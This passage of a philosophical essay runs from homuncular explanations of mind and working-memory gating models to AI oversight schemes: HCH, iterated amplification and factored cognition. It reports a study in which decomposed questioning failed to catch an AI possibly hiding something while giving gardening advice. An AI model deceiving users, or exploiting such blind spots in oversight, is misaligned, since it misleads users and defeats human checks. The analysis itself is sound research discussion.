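Margolis's point is harder to answer. In the interview *intuition pumping*, Dennett told Marshall that living things are made of proteins and other molecules that are not alive, and coloured objects of atoms that have no colour. These examples show that a whole can have a property that none of its parts has, but they don't show that thinking is such a property. To show that, someone has to describe the steps, as Block did for adding.

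Dennett offered a test, which Nizami quotes: if the program works, "we can be certain that all homunculi have been discharged from the theory". The idea is that a computer has a finite number of parts, all mechanical, so a working program can't be relying on an intelligent agent that its author forgot to explain. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the series of agents must go on for ever.

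But the test is too easy. The Aunt Bubbles machine would pass because its program works and contains no little men, even though the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. Dennett's example was a program that understands questions in English. Language models now answer such questions well, but nobody built them by dividing understanding into simpler and simpler jobs. Their success is evidence that machinery can do the work, but it doesn't show whether the work divides in the way Dennett described. So Nizami is wrong that the regress cannot end, but right that Attneave and Dennett were describing a hope in the case of the human mind.

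Nizami proposes that abilities such as interpreting and comparing emerge from the activity of very many neurons. He borrows a classification of emergence from Fromm (2005), which ranges from mild to strong. A clock is a mild case, because its gears together measure time although no single gear does. A homuncular functionalist can accept this kind of emergence, since it is another case of parts that lack the ability of the whole. Strongly emergent properties cannot be deduced from the parts even in principle, and Nizami suggests that true emergence may be incomprehensible. If the mind is emergent in this strong sense, appealing to emergence avoids homunculi without explaining the mind.

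### Parts that do what the whole does

Nizami thinks that theorists cannot make the parts stupid enough. Figdor sees no reason for them to try, because she thinks it is not a fallacy to give a part the same ability as the whole. For example, a planet can rotate, and so can the nuclei of its atoms.

Figdor also thinks that the increasingly stupid homunculi add nothing to an explanation of the mind. The first homunculi were tiny, fully formed people that followers of Aristotle placed in the embryo to explain where adults come from. Seventeenth-century mechanists dropped them because they explained nothing, and Figdor believes the modern ones should be dropped too. A part is supposed to help explain the mind to the extent that it differs from a mind, but it counts as a homunculus only to the extent that it resembles one, so the resemblance doesn't help the explanation.

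Her alternative relies on equations such as the drift-diffusion model of choice between two options, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. A student might have to press one key if a blurred picture shows a face and another if it shows a house. According to the model, the student gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds.

In a simplified version of the model, each glance at the picture points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the student responds as soon as one answer is ahead by a fixed number of glances. If she needs a lead of one, she responds after one glance and is right 70% of the time. If she needs a lead of three, she takes a little over six glances on average and is right about 93% of the time. The model thus accounts for a familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy. Researchers have also fitted it to fruit flies, to find out whether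 a genetic flaw that also affects humans changes how the flies decide. It was not obvious beforehand that the model would fit flies. This appeals to Figdor because the data can settle which things make decisions, including whether neurons do, whatever our intuitions are.

She anticipates the reply that a neuron doesn't *really* decide. Anyone who says this every time scientists apply a psychological word to a part makes homuncular functionalism impossible to refute, and the same complaint fairly applies to Dennett's string of prefixes. But a defender can accept that the neuron decides and ask which ability the model describes. In the simplified version, deciding takes a counter that goes up and down and a device that detects when it reaches a limit, and a machine can easily do both jobs. A person deciding whether to leave her job has to work out what the options are and what would count as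 evidence, and the model covers neither. The neuron and the person may really share an ability, but it may be a small part of what the person can do.

Figdor's argument weakens the second of the four conditions for discharge more than the others. That condition says that each level of parts must be simpler than the level above, which is too strict as a general rule. A part may have the same ability as the whole, provided that someone can explain the ability without calling on yet another agent. The third condition, that a mechanism can replace the lowest parts, still holds. Figdor asks what would be missing if we could explain mechanically, at every level where something decides, how it does so. The answer is probably nothing, but a mechanical account of how a neuron decides has to mention molecules that don't decide, so simpler parts are still needed at a lower level, even if the levels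 in between don't get steadily less intelligent.

Homunculi do add nothing to a finished explanation, but until an explanation is finished they can be useful, as Fodor's little man was, as labels for work not yet explained.

### From obedient clerks to competing neurons

Dennett also came to doubt, for biological reasons, that the parts of a person get steadily more stupid at each lower level. In *Brainstorms* he had called the team of simple agents a committee and said that a machine could replace its lowest members. By 2008 he regretted using the words "committee" and "machine".

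A committee suggests an orderly office with clear lines of reporting. Computers resemble one, since the power supply feeds every circuit whether or not it has been useful, and a scheduler gives each program its turn. Dennett came to believe that neurons, by contrast, have to compete for the energy and raw materials that keep them alive, and that the winners are those that build more effective connections and gain more influence. He said he had ended the series of homunculi "at least one step too early". He did not mean that neurons are conscious; if they were, he wrote, athlete's foot would be too. He also thought that neurons still cooperate well, unlike cancer cells.

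In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* (2013), Dennett still defended the idea that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a laptop. *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes some of his evidence from the same conversation. When Mike Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the areas of its cortex that had represented the separate fingers soon shrank. After he removed the stitches, they returned to roughly their old size. Alvaro Pascual-Leone found that if people wear a blindfold for eight weeks, their visual cortex begins to adapt to touch. Dennett argued that neurons benefit from adapting because an "unemployed" neuron receives fewer neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how nerve cells respond, and will eventually die unless it finds other work.

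One reader in that discussion objected that nothing here requires neurons to have goals, and compared them to a red-black tree, a way of storing data in which no branch gets much longer than the others. From outside, the tree seems to be trying to stay balanced, but the program only follows local rules with no obvious connection to branch length. The objection seems right as far as these experiments go. They show that the brain reassigns its cells, but a fixed rule that makes inactive cells accept new connections might explain this as well as competition would. Saying that a neuron "wants" something again assumes some intelligence, which Dennett still had to explain in terms of chemistry.

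He went further in the interview with Marshall. In 2008 he had been happy to say that a machine could replace a single neuron, but now he found neurons "too agential, too autonomous, too complex" to describe that way. He compared it to a Martian saying that a machine could replace New York City. This might be true, but some of that machine's parts are whole people with biographies and religions. He preferred to say this only of motor proteins, large molecules that move things around inside cells.

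Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, discuss the version in Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he wrote that neurons play more enterprising roles than "the obedient clerks I was imagining them to be". They add evidence that a neuron is more than an on-off switch:

- Neurons pass signals through direct links called gap junctions, and these signals are less regular than the usual spikes.
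- They can release transmitter chemicals into the space around them and so influence a whole network at once.
- They can send each other genetic material through a gene called *Arc*, which may allow an inactive neuron to change as if it had been active.
- A single neuron seems able to carry signals about more than one stimulus.

Dennett gave up the tidy bureaucracy and the idea that neurons are its lowest level. He also came to doubt that any other material could in practice do what neurons do, although he still accepted that it could in principle. But he kept the claim that matters most for discharge, which is that the series ends in parts a machine can replace. In his revised view, it ends inside the neuron, among proteins whose behaviour nobody thinks of as intelligent.

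Conscious Entities considers the change much larger than Dennett admitted. If a neuron's metabolism and its need to survive contribute to thought, then computation alone may not be enough for a mind. Dennett could answer that a computer might fully simulate every neuron, including its needs. The blog doubts this because a simulation always leaves something out, and nobody could be sure that the missing part was unimportant. That is a reason to be cautious about any particular simulation, but it doesn't show that metabolism contributes anything to thought that a computer could not reproduce.

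Gessell and De Brigard worry more specifically that a psychologist and a biologist could each describe their own level correctly and still be unable to connect the two. The psychologist, who works down from the whole person, divides memory into parts that encode and parts that retrieve, and then looks for those parts in the brain. The biologist, who works up from the neurons, might find a network that predicts whether some property is present, because that property is relevant to how the network works. The property may not appear anywhere in the psychologist's analysis of memory. If a scan then showed the network becoming active while somebody remembered a name, it would be unclear whether to call the network a retriever.

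They present this as a possibility and don't describe an actual network that fits neither account. The possibility may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. The workers in Block's refrigerator factory care about their wages, but a description of how the assembly line makes refrigerators can be correct without mentioning them. A manager who wanted to know why the line keeps running, though, would have to find out how the wages get people to do their jobs. Dennett's later picture of the brain leaves a similar gap. Conscious Entities complains that he never made clear how a struggle between rival drafts of a thought could produce a well-formed sentence, and that competing neurons raise the same problem. In the original committee, the flow chart showed who did what. If neurons compete for influence instead, a theorist has to explain how the competition produces an organisation that can do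 the work of the flow chart.

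## Has cognitive science ever replaced an inner controller with a mechanism?

Psychologists who study working memory have had a homunculus in their theories since 1974, and some have tried to build a mechanism that does its job. Working memory is the small store that people use to keep information in mind while they work with it, such as the carried 1 when they add 48 and 38 in their heads.

### Baddeley's central executive

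Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch loaded people's short-term memory with irrelevant material and then had them reason, follow prose or learn lists of words. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, recall that a full load moderately impaired all three activities, while a load well below people's limit had little or no effect. If the activities had depended on short-term memory alone, a full load should have been catastrophic. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that people also relied on something else, which they called the central executive. It had a limited capacity and handled whatever needed deliberate attention, such as choosing what to attend to, switching between tasks and inhibiting a habitual response.

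The other parts of the theory were simpler. A "phonological loop" keeps speech sounds available by silent repetition, and a "visuospatial sketchpad" holds images and locations. Baddeley, Hitch and others later built computer models of the loop that reproduced several effects found in people, but Hitch and colleagues concede that these models have no executive control. They also accept that the executive was at first open to the charge of being "little more than a label for the homunculus". They defend the idea by saying it drew attention to a problem and set the agenda for research, much as Fodor defended the little man with the library.

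Baddeley later borrowed a model of action from Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, which gave the executive less to do. In familiar situations, well-practised routines compete and the one that best fits the circumstances wins. A supervisor steps in only when this fails or the situation is new. A commuter can drive her usual route without the supervisor, but needs it when the road is closed. The model replaces only part of the controller with a mechanism, because competition between routines explains the ordinary drive, but the supervisor still has to work out what to do about the closed road.

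Splitting the supervisor into specialists doesn't necessarily help. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, complain that many theories rely on a set of homunculi with jobs like "response inhibition" or "updating" and never explain how the homunculi do those jobs. Suppose a driver is about to pull out and stops because a cyclist appears. Saying that her response inhibition worked only restates that she stopped. Verbruggen and colleagues instead propose three more basic processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. This at least lets researchers ask separate questions, such as whether she stopped late because she saw the cyclist late or because her foot was already moving. But their account also includes task rules in memory that adjust the three processes, and anyone using it has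 to explain how the right rule gets into memory at the right time.

### A gate that learns when to open

Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, tried to explain that. Their main example is a laboratory task called 1-2-AX. Symbols appear one at a time, and the player presses the right-hand key when a target sequence is complete and the left-hand key otherwise. The target is an A followed immediately by an X if the last digit was a 1, or a B followed immediately by a Y if it was a 2. Other symbols, such as C, are distractions.

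A player who remembered only the previous letter would have to guess whenever an X followed an A, because that pair counts only after a 1. So she has to keep the digit for a long time while replacing the letter often. Her memory has to let in the A but block enough other symbols that it doesn't lose the digit. An inner executive could decide what to keep each time, but Hazy and colleagues instead use many small stores, each with its own gate.

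The stores are in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They consist of "stripes", small groups of neurons that can keep one another active after a symbol has disappeared, and Hazy and colleagues estimate that a person may have as many as 20,000 of them. The gates are in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that also help to select movements. Normally the basal ganglia keep a brake on the circuit that updates a stripe. When "Go" neurons fire they release the brake, and the stripe stores whatever is coming in. "NoGo" neurons work against them and keep the brake on. If the symbols are 1, C, A and X, a trained network does the following:

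1. At the 1, Go neurons open one stripe, which stores the digit.
2. At the C, no Go neurons fire. The C causes some brief activity and the 1 stays where it is.
3. At the A, Go neurons open a different stripe, which stores the letter.
4. At the X, the incoming X together with the stored 1 and A triggers a press of the right-hand key.

None of these neurons needs to understand the rules of the game. Each responds to what is on the screen and what the stripes already hold, according to the strength of its connections. But the network succeeds only if the right connections are strong. If a programmer had set them by hand, the knowledge of what to store would have come from the programmer, as the Aunt Bubbles machine's replies did. Hazy and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that without a way to learn when to open the gates, they would need "some kind of intelligent homunculus" to control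 the gates.

Learning depends on dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release. In the model, a rise in dopamine after a good result strengthens Go connections, and a fall after a bad one strengthens NoGo connections. This learning is difficult because storing the 1 brings no reward until an A and an X arrive later.

The solution uses a known fact about dopamine neurons. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone before a reward, the neurons at first fire at the reward, but later they fire at the tone. In the model, a stripe initially stores the 1 by chance. If it still holds the 1 when the A and the X have arrived, the network can press the correct key and get a reward. Since the stored 1 is active at that moment, the network can learn that it predicts reward. Dopamine then starts to rise as soon as a 1 appears, which is the right time to strengthen the connections that store it. Storing a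 C interferes with useful information and causes errors, so dopamine falls and the gate learns to stay shut.

With this arrangement the network learned the 1-2-AX task purely by trial and error. The details of the learning rule are less settled. Temporal difference learning, the most common theory of dopamine, passes predictions back from each moment to the one before, and a single unpredictable event can break the chain. Since the symbols in 1-2-AX are almost entirely unpredictable, Hazy and colleagues replaced temporal difference learning with two simpler rules. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* (2013) describes a rival model by Moustafa and Maida that keeps temporal difference learning and also learns what to hold in memory, so the general idea doesn't depend on one particular rule.

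### How well the gate has held up

By 2006 a larger version of the network could do at least four of the ten tasks on its designers' list. Two were 1-2-AX and a simpler version without the digits. Two others were the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green, and a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. Like people, the network was slower when word and ink conflicted. The Stroop and card-sorting tasks involve inhibiting a habit and switching rules, two of the executive's original jobs. But the network had reproduced only the basic features of human performance, and its designers had not yet tested it in detail or trained it on all the tasks together.

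They also tested predictions about people. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine, so patients off medication should learn well from bad outcomes and poorly from good ones, and medication should reverse this. The patients behaved as predicted, while healthy people of the same age showed no such difference. That experiment tested choices between options, so it supports the learning rule but doesn't show that the rule controls memory. A drug study came closer to showing that. Young volunteers took a low dose of haloperidol, which at that dose increases bursts of dopamine. They became better at updating their memory with relevant letters, but had more trouble ignoring the same letters when these later became distractions. Both effects would be expected if dopamine had strengthened a habit of storing those letters.

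The model also predicted that the digit and the letter in 1-2-AX would occupy different parts of the prefrontal cortex. Brain scans matched this prediction, with the digit further forward. But every stripe in the model has access to the same information, so the model doesn't explain why the digit is in front.

Later work has mostly supported the gate, with some qualifications. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* (2021) fitted mathematical models to people's responses and got results consistent with gating, but opening or closing the gate always meant changing from one kind of trial to another, so the change may account for some of the effect attributed to gating. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (2025) distinguishes updates that need a gate from those that need only attention, so gating may explain less of memory than its inventors hoped. Soni and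 Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, extended the approach with a network that learns to store several items in the same group of neurons, which lets it remember more items less precisely. The network adjusts this strategy to the demands of the task, so learning determines how it uses its memory stores as well as when it opens them.

### What the model takes for granted

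The designers built the stripes, the loops and the brake. They also supplied inputs that identify each object's shape, colour and size, so the network doesn't have to recognise anything. Another input specifies the task. The larger version also has an input that can indicate whether to store, ignore or recall an item. Where the network relies on that input, part of the gating decision comes from outside, so success on the task is weaker evidence that learning has replaced the executive.

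The reward raises a subtler problem, because the program that runs the experiment has to track the last digit and the last letter to reward the right key at the right time. The program can therefore already do what the network is learning to do, which looks like relocation. However, it only scores key presses and doesn't specify what to store, so the network has to discover for itself how to use its memory. Distillation in AI training, where one model learns to reproduce another's answers, gives the learner much more of the finished ability. Outside the laboratory, a reward often doesn't require anybody who knows the rule. A cook who forgets that the oven is on will burn the dinner whether or not anyone is keeping track. The cook's brain still has to register burnt food as bad, but that takes much less intelligence than remembering the oven.

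This seems to me the real achievement of the model, whatever becomes of its anatomy.

 

Learning can organise simple parts into a competent whole without an inner planner, so a theorist can explain where the organisation came from without assuming the ability to plan. The explanation then depends on the learning process and its training signal. If a bug in the experiment rewarded the right-hand key for A and X after a 2, the same network would learn the wrong game just as readily.

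The model doesn't explain how the executive can take on new tasks so quickly. A person can start on one after a few sentences of instruction and a little practice, while a monkey needs months of training. Hazy and colleagues call the source of these "smarts" perhaps the greatest mystery in the field, and admit that neural networks had so far been closer to the monkey, or worse. They suggest that people spend their long childhood learning basic operations that they can later recombine.

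They took some encouragement from an earlier network by Rougier and others, which learned to name, match and compare features of simple pictures. The experimenters trained it on each task with only about 30% of the pictures, then tested it on pictures it had seen only in other tasks. Only the version with an intact prefrontal layer and gate did well. This flexibility is useful, but applying a familiar task to a new picture is easier than learning a new task from a description. *Cognitive Control*, a blog post that credits gating models with removing the homunculus, also warns that most models of control deal with simple laboratory tasks and don't scale up to everyday activities such as making coffee.

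Some psychologists would now drop the executive altogether. Verbruggen (2016), in *Executive Control of Actions Across Time and Space*, argues that control emerges from an interactive, competitive network, a view that resembles Dennett's later picture of neurons as competitors. Hitch and colleagues consider this premature because nobody has shown how distributed processes would do everything attributed to the executive, including focusing attention, planning, monitoring emotions and setting goals. The gating model explains updating well and switching and inhibiting partially, but it explains little about planning.

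### Choosing where to divide a task

Planning matters especially here because a planner has to decide how to divide a task. Suppose a traveller wants to reach a town six roads away, and three roads lead onward from every town. If she considers every route of six roads, she has 3⁶, or 729, to compare. If she first plans a route to a bridge three roads away, and then another from the bridge to her destination, she has 27 routes to compare for each half, or 54 in all. But if the bridge is out of her way, her journey will be longer than necessary.

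In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) propose that people choose subgoals that let them plan with as little computation as possible while still doing the task well. They compared the proposal's predictions with those of two other accounts of what makes a good subgoal, using 11,117 different tasks, each a network of points joined by links. They then studied the choices of 806 people on 30 randomly selected networks. The choices fitted the proposal better than the two rivals, and best fitted a simple rule that the proposal justifies, that of preferring points that lie on many of the shortest routes.

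The simple rule matters because calculating the full trade-off could bring the homunculus back. Working out how much effort planning would take with every possible subgoal would itself require a great deal of planning, which the subgoals were meant to avoid. This is close to Ryle's regress, in which every intelligent act requires an earlier one. A traveller who just heads for the busy bridge avoids the regress, though she still has to know which places are busy.

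That knowledge could come from experience. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks develop human-like subgoal preferences as they learn to navigate such networks of points. If people acquire their preferences in a similar way, no inner planner has to compare the possible subgoals first. But these experiments provide the points and links in advance, whereas someone organising a house move has to work out the possible steps before she can prefer any of them.

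## How do oversight schemes split up questions, and what must each worker already be able to do?

Anyone checking an AI system's work has to identify the possible steps. The best-known proposals for dividing up hard questions leave this to a person.

### Hugh consults himself

In *Humans consulting HCH*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh is asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". He wanted to give developers a precise definition, which they could approximate, of what a person would conclude after thinking a question through with as much help as they liked. He doesn't expect anyone to build HCH itself.

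Taken literally, the definition is circular. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. More than one set of answers may also fit the definition. Even a silly answer fits if every Hugh who reads it is persuaded to repeat it, because it is then exactly what Hugh would say after consulting the machine.

A limit on depth avoids both problems:

- At depth 0, Hugh answers alone.
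- At depth *n*, Hugh may put sub-questions to copies of the depth *n* − 1 system before he answers.

Each level now depends only on the one below, and the series ends with a Hugh who has nobody to ask. This avoids the regress in the theory of vision, where every inner viewer needed another one, but only because the last Hugh can already answer questions.

The number of workers grows quickly as the tree gets deeper. If everyone above the bottom asks three sub-questions and there are ten levels below the top, the bottom level has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, workers and the whole tree has 88,573. Somebody asked Christiano how hard a problem a tree with ten levels could solve if each person had a day and could ask ten sub-questions. Such a tree would have more than 1.1 billion workers and use about three million years of their time. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to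 general relativity, but said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner was unconvinced, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

### A bus contract

Suppose Hugh, a town councillor, has a 300-page contract for a bus service and wants to know whether it will cost the town more than £2 million over five years. He is at depth 2 in a small tree, so there are two levels below him, and nobody in the tree has time to read more than a page or two.

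| Worker | Question | What the worker sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Will the contract cost more than £2 million over five years? | £1.5 million in fees, £750,000 for mileage, £150,000 back from fares | Yes, about £2.1 million |
| Middle | What are the fixed fees over five years? | £300,000 a year, with no increases | £1.5 million |
| Middle | What are the mileage charges over five years? | 100,000 miles a year, at £1.50 a mile | £750,000 |
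| Middle | How much will the town get back from fares over five years? | 20,000 passengers a year, at £1.50 each | £150,000 |
| Bottom (one of six) | What yearly fee does page 12 set? | Page 12 | £300,000 |

All ten workers are Hugh, and any of them could do the others' jobs, but they see different parts of the task. The worker at the bottom doesn't know why anyone wants the figure on page 12, the workers in the middle never open the contract, and the worker at the top sees three sums of money.

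Every worker has to understand the question. Those above the bottom level also have to decide how to split it, judge the replies and combine them. For example, the top worker must know that fares reduce the cost, and a middle worker should be suspicious if the yearly fee comes back as £300. The split matters most, because if page 212 makes the town pay for fuel above a certain price and nobody asks about fuel, ten careful workers will still get the wrong total.

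Splitting a question also can't supply facts that none of the workers has. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) describes a system that can't answer whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, which is 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for the two amounts separately can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. If the system couldn't give those amounts, asking more copies of it wouldn't help.

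### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody can employ 88,573 copies of Hugh. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get the benefit of the tree without running it. It repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the previous model to help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the method, which in symbols is:

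A(*n* + 1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(*n*)))

H is the person and A(*n*) is the model after *n* rounds of training. In the Amplify step, H receives a question, asks copies of A(*n*) sub-questions, and uses their replies to write an answer. This takes longer than asking A(*n*) directly, but the answer should be better. The Distil step trains a new model to produce the same answer without the intermediate questions, which should be faster. A model that only imitates H and the copies can at best match them, and in the experiments it was always somewhat less accurate.

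The first model, A(0), answers at random, so H has to answer alone, and A(1) learns to answer the questions that H can manage without help. A(1) therefore approximates HCH at depth 0. When H consults A(1), they approximate depth 1 together, and A(2) learns to imitate them. If everything went perfectly, A(11) would answer as well as the ten-level tree, even though each answer in A(11)'s training data would have taken only one person and three calls to a model.

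In the actual implementation, training runs continuously, not in separate rounds. Another model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, so H has to demonstrate this only some of the time.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI compare the method to the one behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and a search that uses the network many times to find better ones. The network is then trained to suggest the moves the search found. The rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the training a fixed standard. Iterated amplification has no such standard, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits the questions and combines the replies. The researchers give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport, which requires deciding how much a saving now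 is worth against a benefit in twenty years, and which risks the city should accept. They hope the model will learn to make these value judgements as it learns the rest of the task.

Iterated amplification was tested on five puzzles. In one, the model sees a fixed rule for rearranging 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find its position after 32 repetitions, the model can ask where it is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after another 16. Each of those questions splits in the same way until only single repetitions remain, which the model can look up. Amplification learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. Teaching a model to divide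 a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than showing it the solutions.

A hand-written program played the part of H in all of these experiments. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. As with Block's multiplication program, whoever wrote the instructions supplied the insight that halving the problem works.

Another of the puzzles, finding the shortest route between two points in a network, shows that a sub-question doesn't have to be easier than the question. To find the first step, the program puts that same question to the current model. It then compares the model's answer with a rival, sometimes just a neighbouring point picked at random, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. A theory of vision would fail if one part had to do the whole job, but the program can work this way because it only has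 to improve on the model's answer, which can be poor. Iterated amplification needs a person with several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone.

### Fifteen minutes each

In 2018 the non-profit Ought was studying how much human thinking people could divide up this way, in a project it called factored cognition. A participant opens a workspace containing a question and can either answer it or ask sub-questions, which other participants answer in workspaces of their own. Each participant sees only their own question, the replies to their sub-questions and any attached documents. Ought suggested a limit of about 15 minutes per person, and at that rate the tree with 88,573 workers would take more than 22,000 hours of work.

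The time limit is meant to stop workers from building up a private understanding of the problem, so that all of the reasoning that connects one worker to another has to be written down. Ought contrasted this with the usual way of training AI, which rewards results without directly supervising the reasoning behind them. Ought thought a model would be easier to trust if it learned from recorded steps that people approved of.

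Participants can also pass on links to material they haven't read. For example, someone can ask why the main character in a novel crashed the car, and attach the whole novel. This lets the group carry out any algorithm. Ought rightly concluded that if such a group fails at a problem, it must have failed to find the right program through short tasks, since it could certainly have run it.

Ought's own examples suggest how hard that could be. Most readers can tell at once whether two sentences contradict each other, but a method that relies on their feel for the language won't work for a language none of them knows. Ought suggested working out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its smaller phrases, and acknowledged that getting this split right would be substantially harder than judging the sentences. It was also unsure how to handle a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook,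 because a reader who gets that far has spent weeks learning the concepts needed to solve it, which is longer than any participant has.

One possible remedy is to use the tree for planning as well. A participant first asks what approach to take, then asks someone else to carry it out. If finding the approach is also difficult, somebody can ask how to find one, which is Ryle's regress again. With a limit on depth, somebody must eventually choose an approach without asking for one, and the choice may not be sensible. Ought later tried factored cognition with programmers working in relay.

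### The four conditions

Homuncular functionalism and HCH both describe a team whose members each do less than the whole team. The four conditions for discharge show where they differ.

If HCH works at all, it meets the condition that each part is less capable than the whole, because Hugh would not need his 88,572 helpers if he could do as well alone.

HCH fails the condition that each level of parts be simpler than the one above. The questions get simpler on the way down, but the workers stay the same. In a passage from *Brainstorms* reprinted in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett's lowest homunculi need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, whereas the lowest worker in HCH could do the top worker's job. A depth 3 system is less capable than a depth 4 system, but the decline stops at a complete human being. HCH deliberately puts a whole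 person in the middle, where Attneave's nest of homunculi risked having something that sees.

Whether a mechanism can replace the lowest workers depends on their jobs. A simple program could probably find the fee on page 12, and a calculator could multiply it by five. But the workers above them would still have to think of the questions. In Block's multiplying machine, the wiring fixes how the work is divided beforehand, whereas in HCH everyone above the bottom has to decide how to divide it while the system runs.

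This also makes it hard to meet the last condition, that the theorist states the organisation openly. The rule for HCH takes only two lines, but the intelligence is in the splits, which Hugh has to think of. The Aunt Bubbles machine also had a two-line rule, and all its intelligence was in the stored replies. HCH does leave a complete record of what Hugh asked, which helps anyone checking his work, but the record doesn't explain how he thought of the questions. Distillation then discards the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not follow the steps that produced its training data, and may treat the problem as a whole.

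Christiano's own analysis supports this. He starts with a system that does nothing and amplifies it repeatedly. He shows that the result, after any number of rounds, is equivalent to a simple procedure that calls only on H, though it may do so an astronomical number of times. HCH therefore starts with human competence. If Hugh alone can answer 60 questions out of 100 and his tree can answer 75, the tree might explain the extra 15, but not the 60 he could already answer. Even the extra 15 depend on splits that he had to think of.

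### Is this a flaw?

Defenders can accept that comparison, because nobody offered HCH as an account of what thinking is. Christiano presents amplification as the problem of improving on an ability one already has, and he allows up to a day of work to better what the existing system does in a second. Christiano and colleagues add that ten copies working together are worth imitating even if they do only 10% better than one. They argue that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people because there are no office politics. If Figdor is right that it is no fallacy for a part to share the ability of the whole, then HCH is an even clearer case than the mind, because its designers, like the bakery manager, don't have to explain their workers' competence.

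This seems to me a complete answer to the charge of fallacy, but it doesn't establish that the method works, because a 10% gain in one round doesn't guarantee another in the next. Christiano uses the word "obstruction" for a line between weaker and stronger systems that amplification can't cross. In his example, a person's brain holds an arbitrary yes or no for every possible string of ones and zeros. The only way to learn an answer is to read the string to the person at one digit per second. If each copy of the person is available for an hour, nobody will ever learn the answer for a string that takes an hour and a second to read, no matter how many copies there are. Christiano would care about this only if the answers weren't really arbitrary but contained something useful, such as skill at making predictions. A more ordinary case might be a doctor whose hunches about a patient form only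 after a week on the ward, so a team of her copies with a day each might never have them.

Critics are more worried about the splits. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* says that people's ability to divide tasks is hard to scale up to complex ones, but Christiano and colleagues write that dividing a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without the model's help. Both claims can be right because they apply to different workers. If Hugh has plenty of time and can see the whole problem, he can always skip the splitting and answer the question himself, so taking part in the scheme can't be harder for him than solving the problem. But if every worker has 15 minutes and sees only a fragment, finding a split that works within those limits can be much harder than the original task, as it is with the two sentences. Tighter limits on the workers make each step easier to check but require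 more skill from whoever does the splitting.

Christiano raised this possibility early, writing that capability amplification might turn out to be "a restatement of the original problem", although he thought that starting from an existing system and having so much time should be large advantages. Another objection is that workers who each see so little of the task could end up running a program that none of them understands.

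### When the model chooses the split

In HCH every worker is a person. In iterated amplification the first helpers are much weaker than people, so the person does nearly all the work at the start and hands over more of it as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues expected that a capable enough model could eventually choose the sub-questions too. The finished system would then contain no person, and in that sense a machine would have replaced the homunculus. But the machine would have learned its job by imitating a person who could already do it, so the scheme comes closer to moving intelligence than to explaining it.

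Researchers still use these ideas, though they now start with far more capable models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification among proposals for extending human judgement with AI, along with debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. It describes which tasks divide usefully as an open question. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing schemes assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every piece. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that turns a large task into a tree of small decisions. Users choose between options or rank them, and the system applies their preferences to later decisions. They don't need to understand the whole task, so they don't need to be able to divide it.

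Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a scheme in which a model, GPT-5-mini, divides up the questions. The model was about 19 percentage points more accurate than the human participants across a wide range of questions. For the questions it was least confident about, it wrote an average of about nine sub-questions each and answered them all. People then answered the roughly one-fifth of sub-questions that the model was unsure of, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

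Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts, but fell by nearly 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight sets, and the participants were not experts, so the exact sizes mean little. The method brought no improvement on three sets of questions about deception, and Xu and colleagues looked into why. Given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something while giving gardening advice, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening. People could answer them all correctly without considering whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

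## If no worker understands the answer, where does the competence lie?

The people who answered questions about gardening understood every question, but the team still missed the deception. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the opposite case to Christiano, in which a team reaches the right answer although none of its members understands it.

### One day to learn algebra

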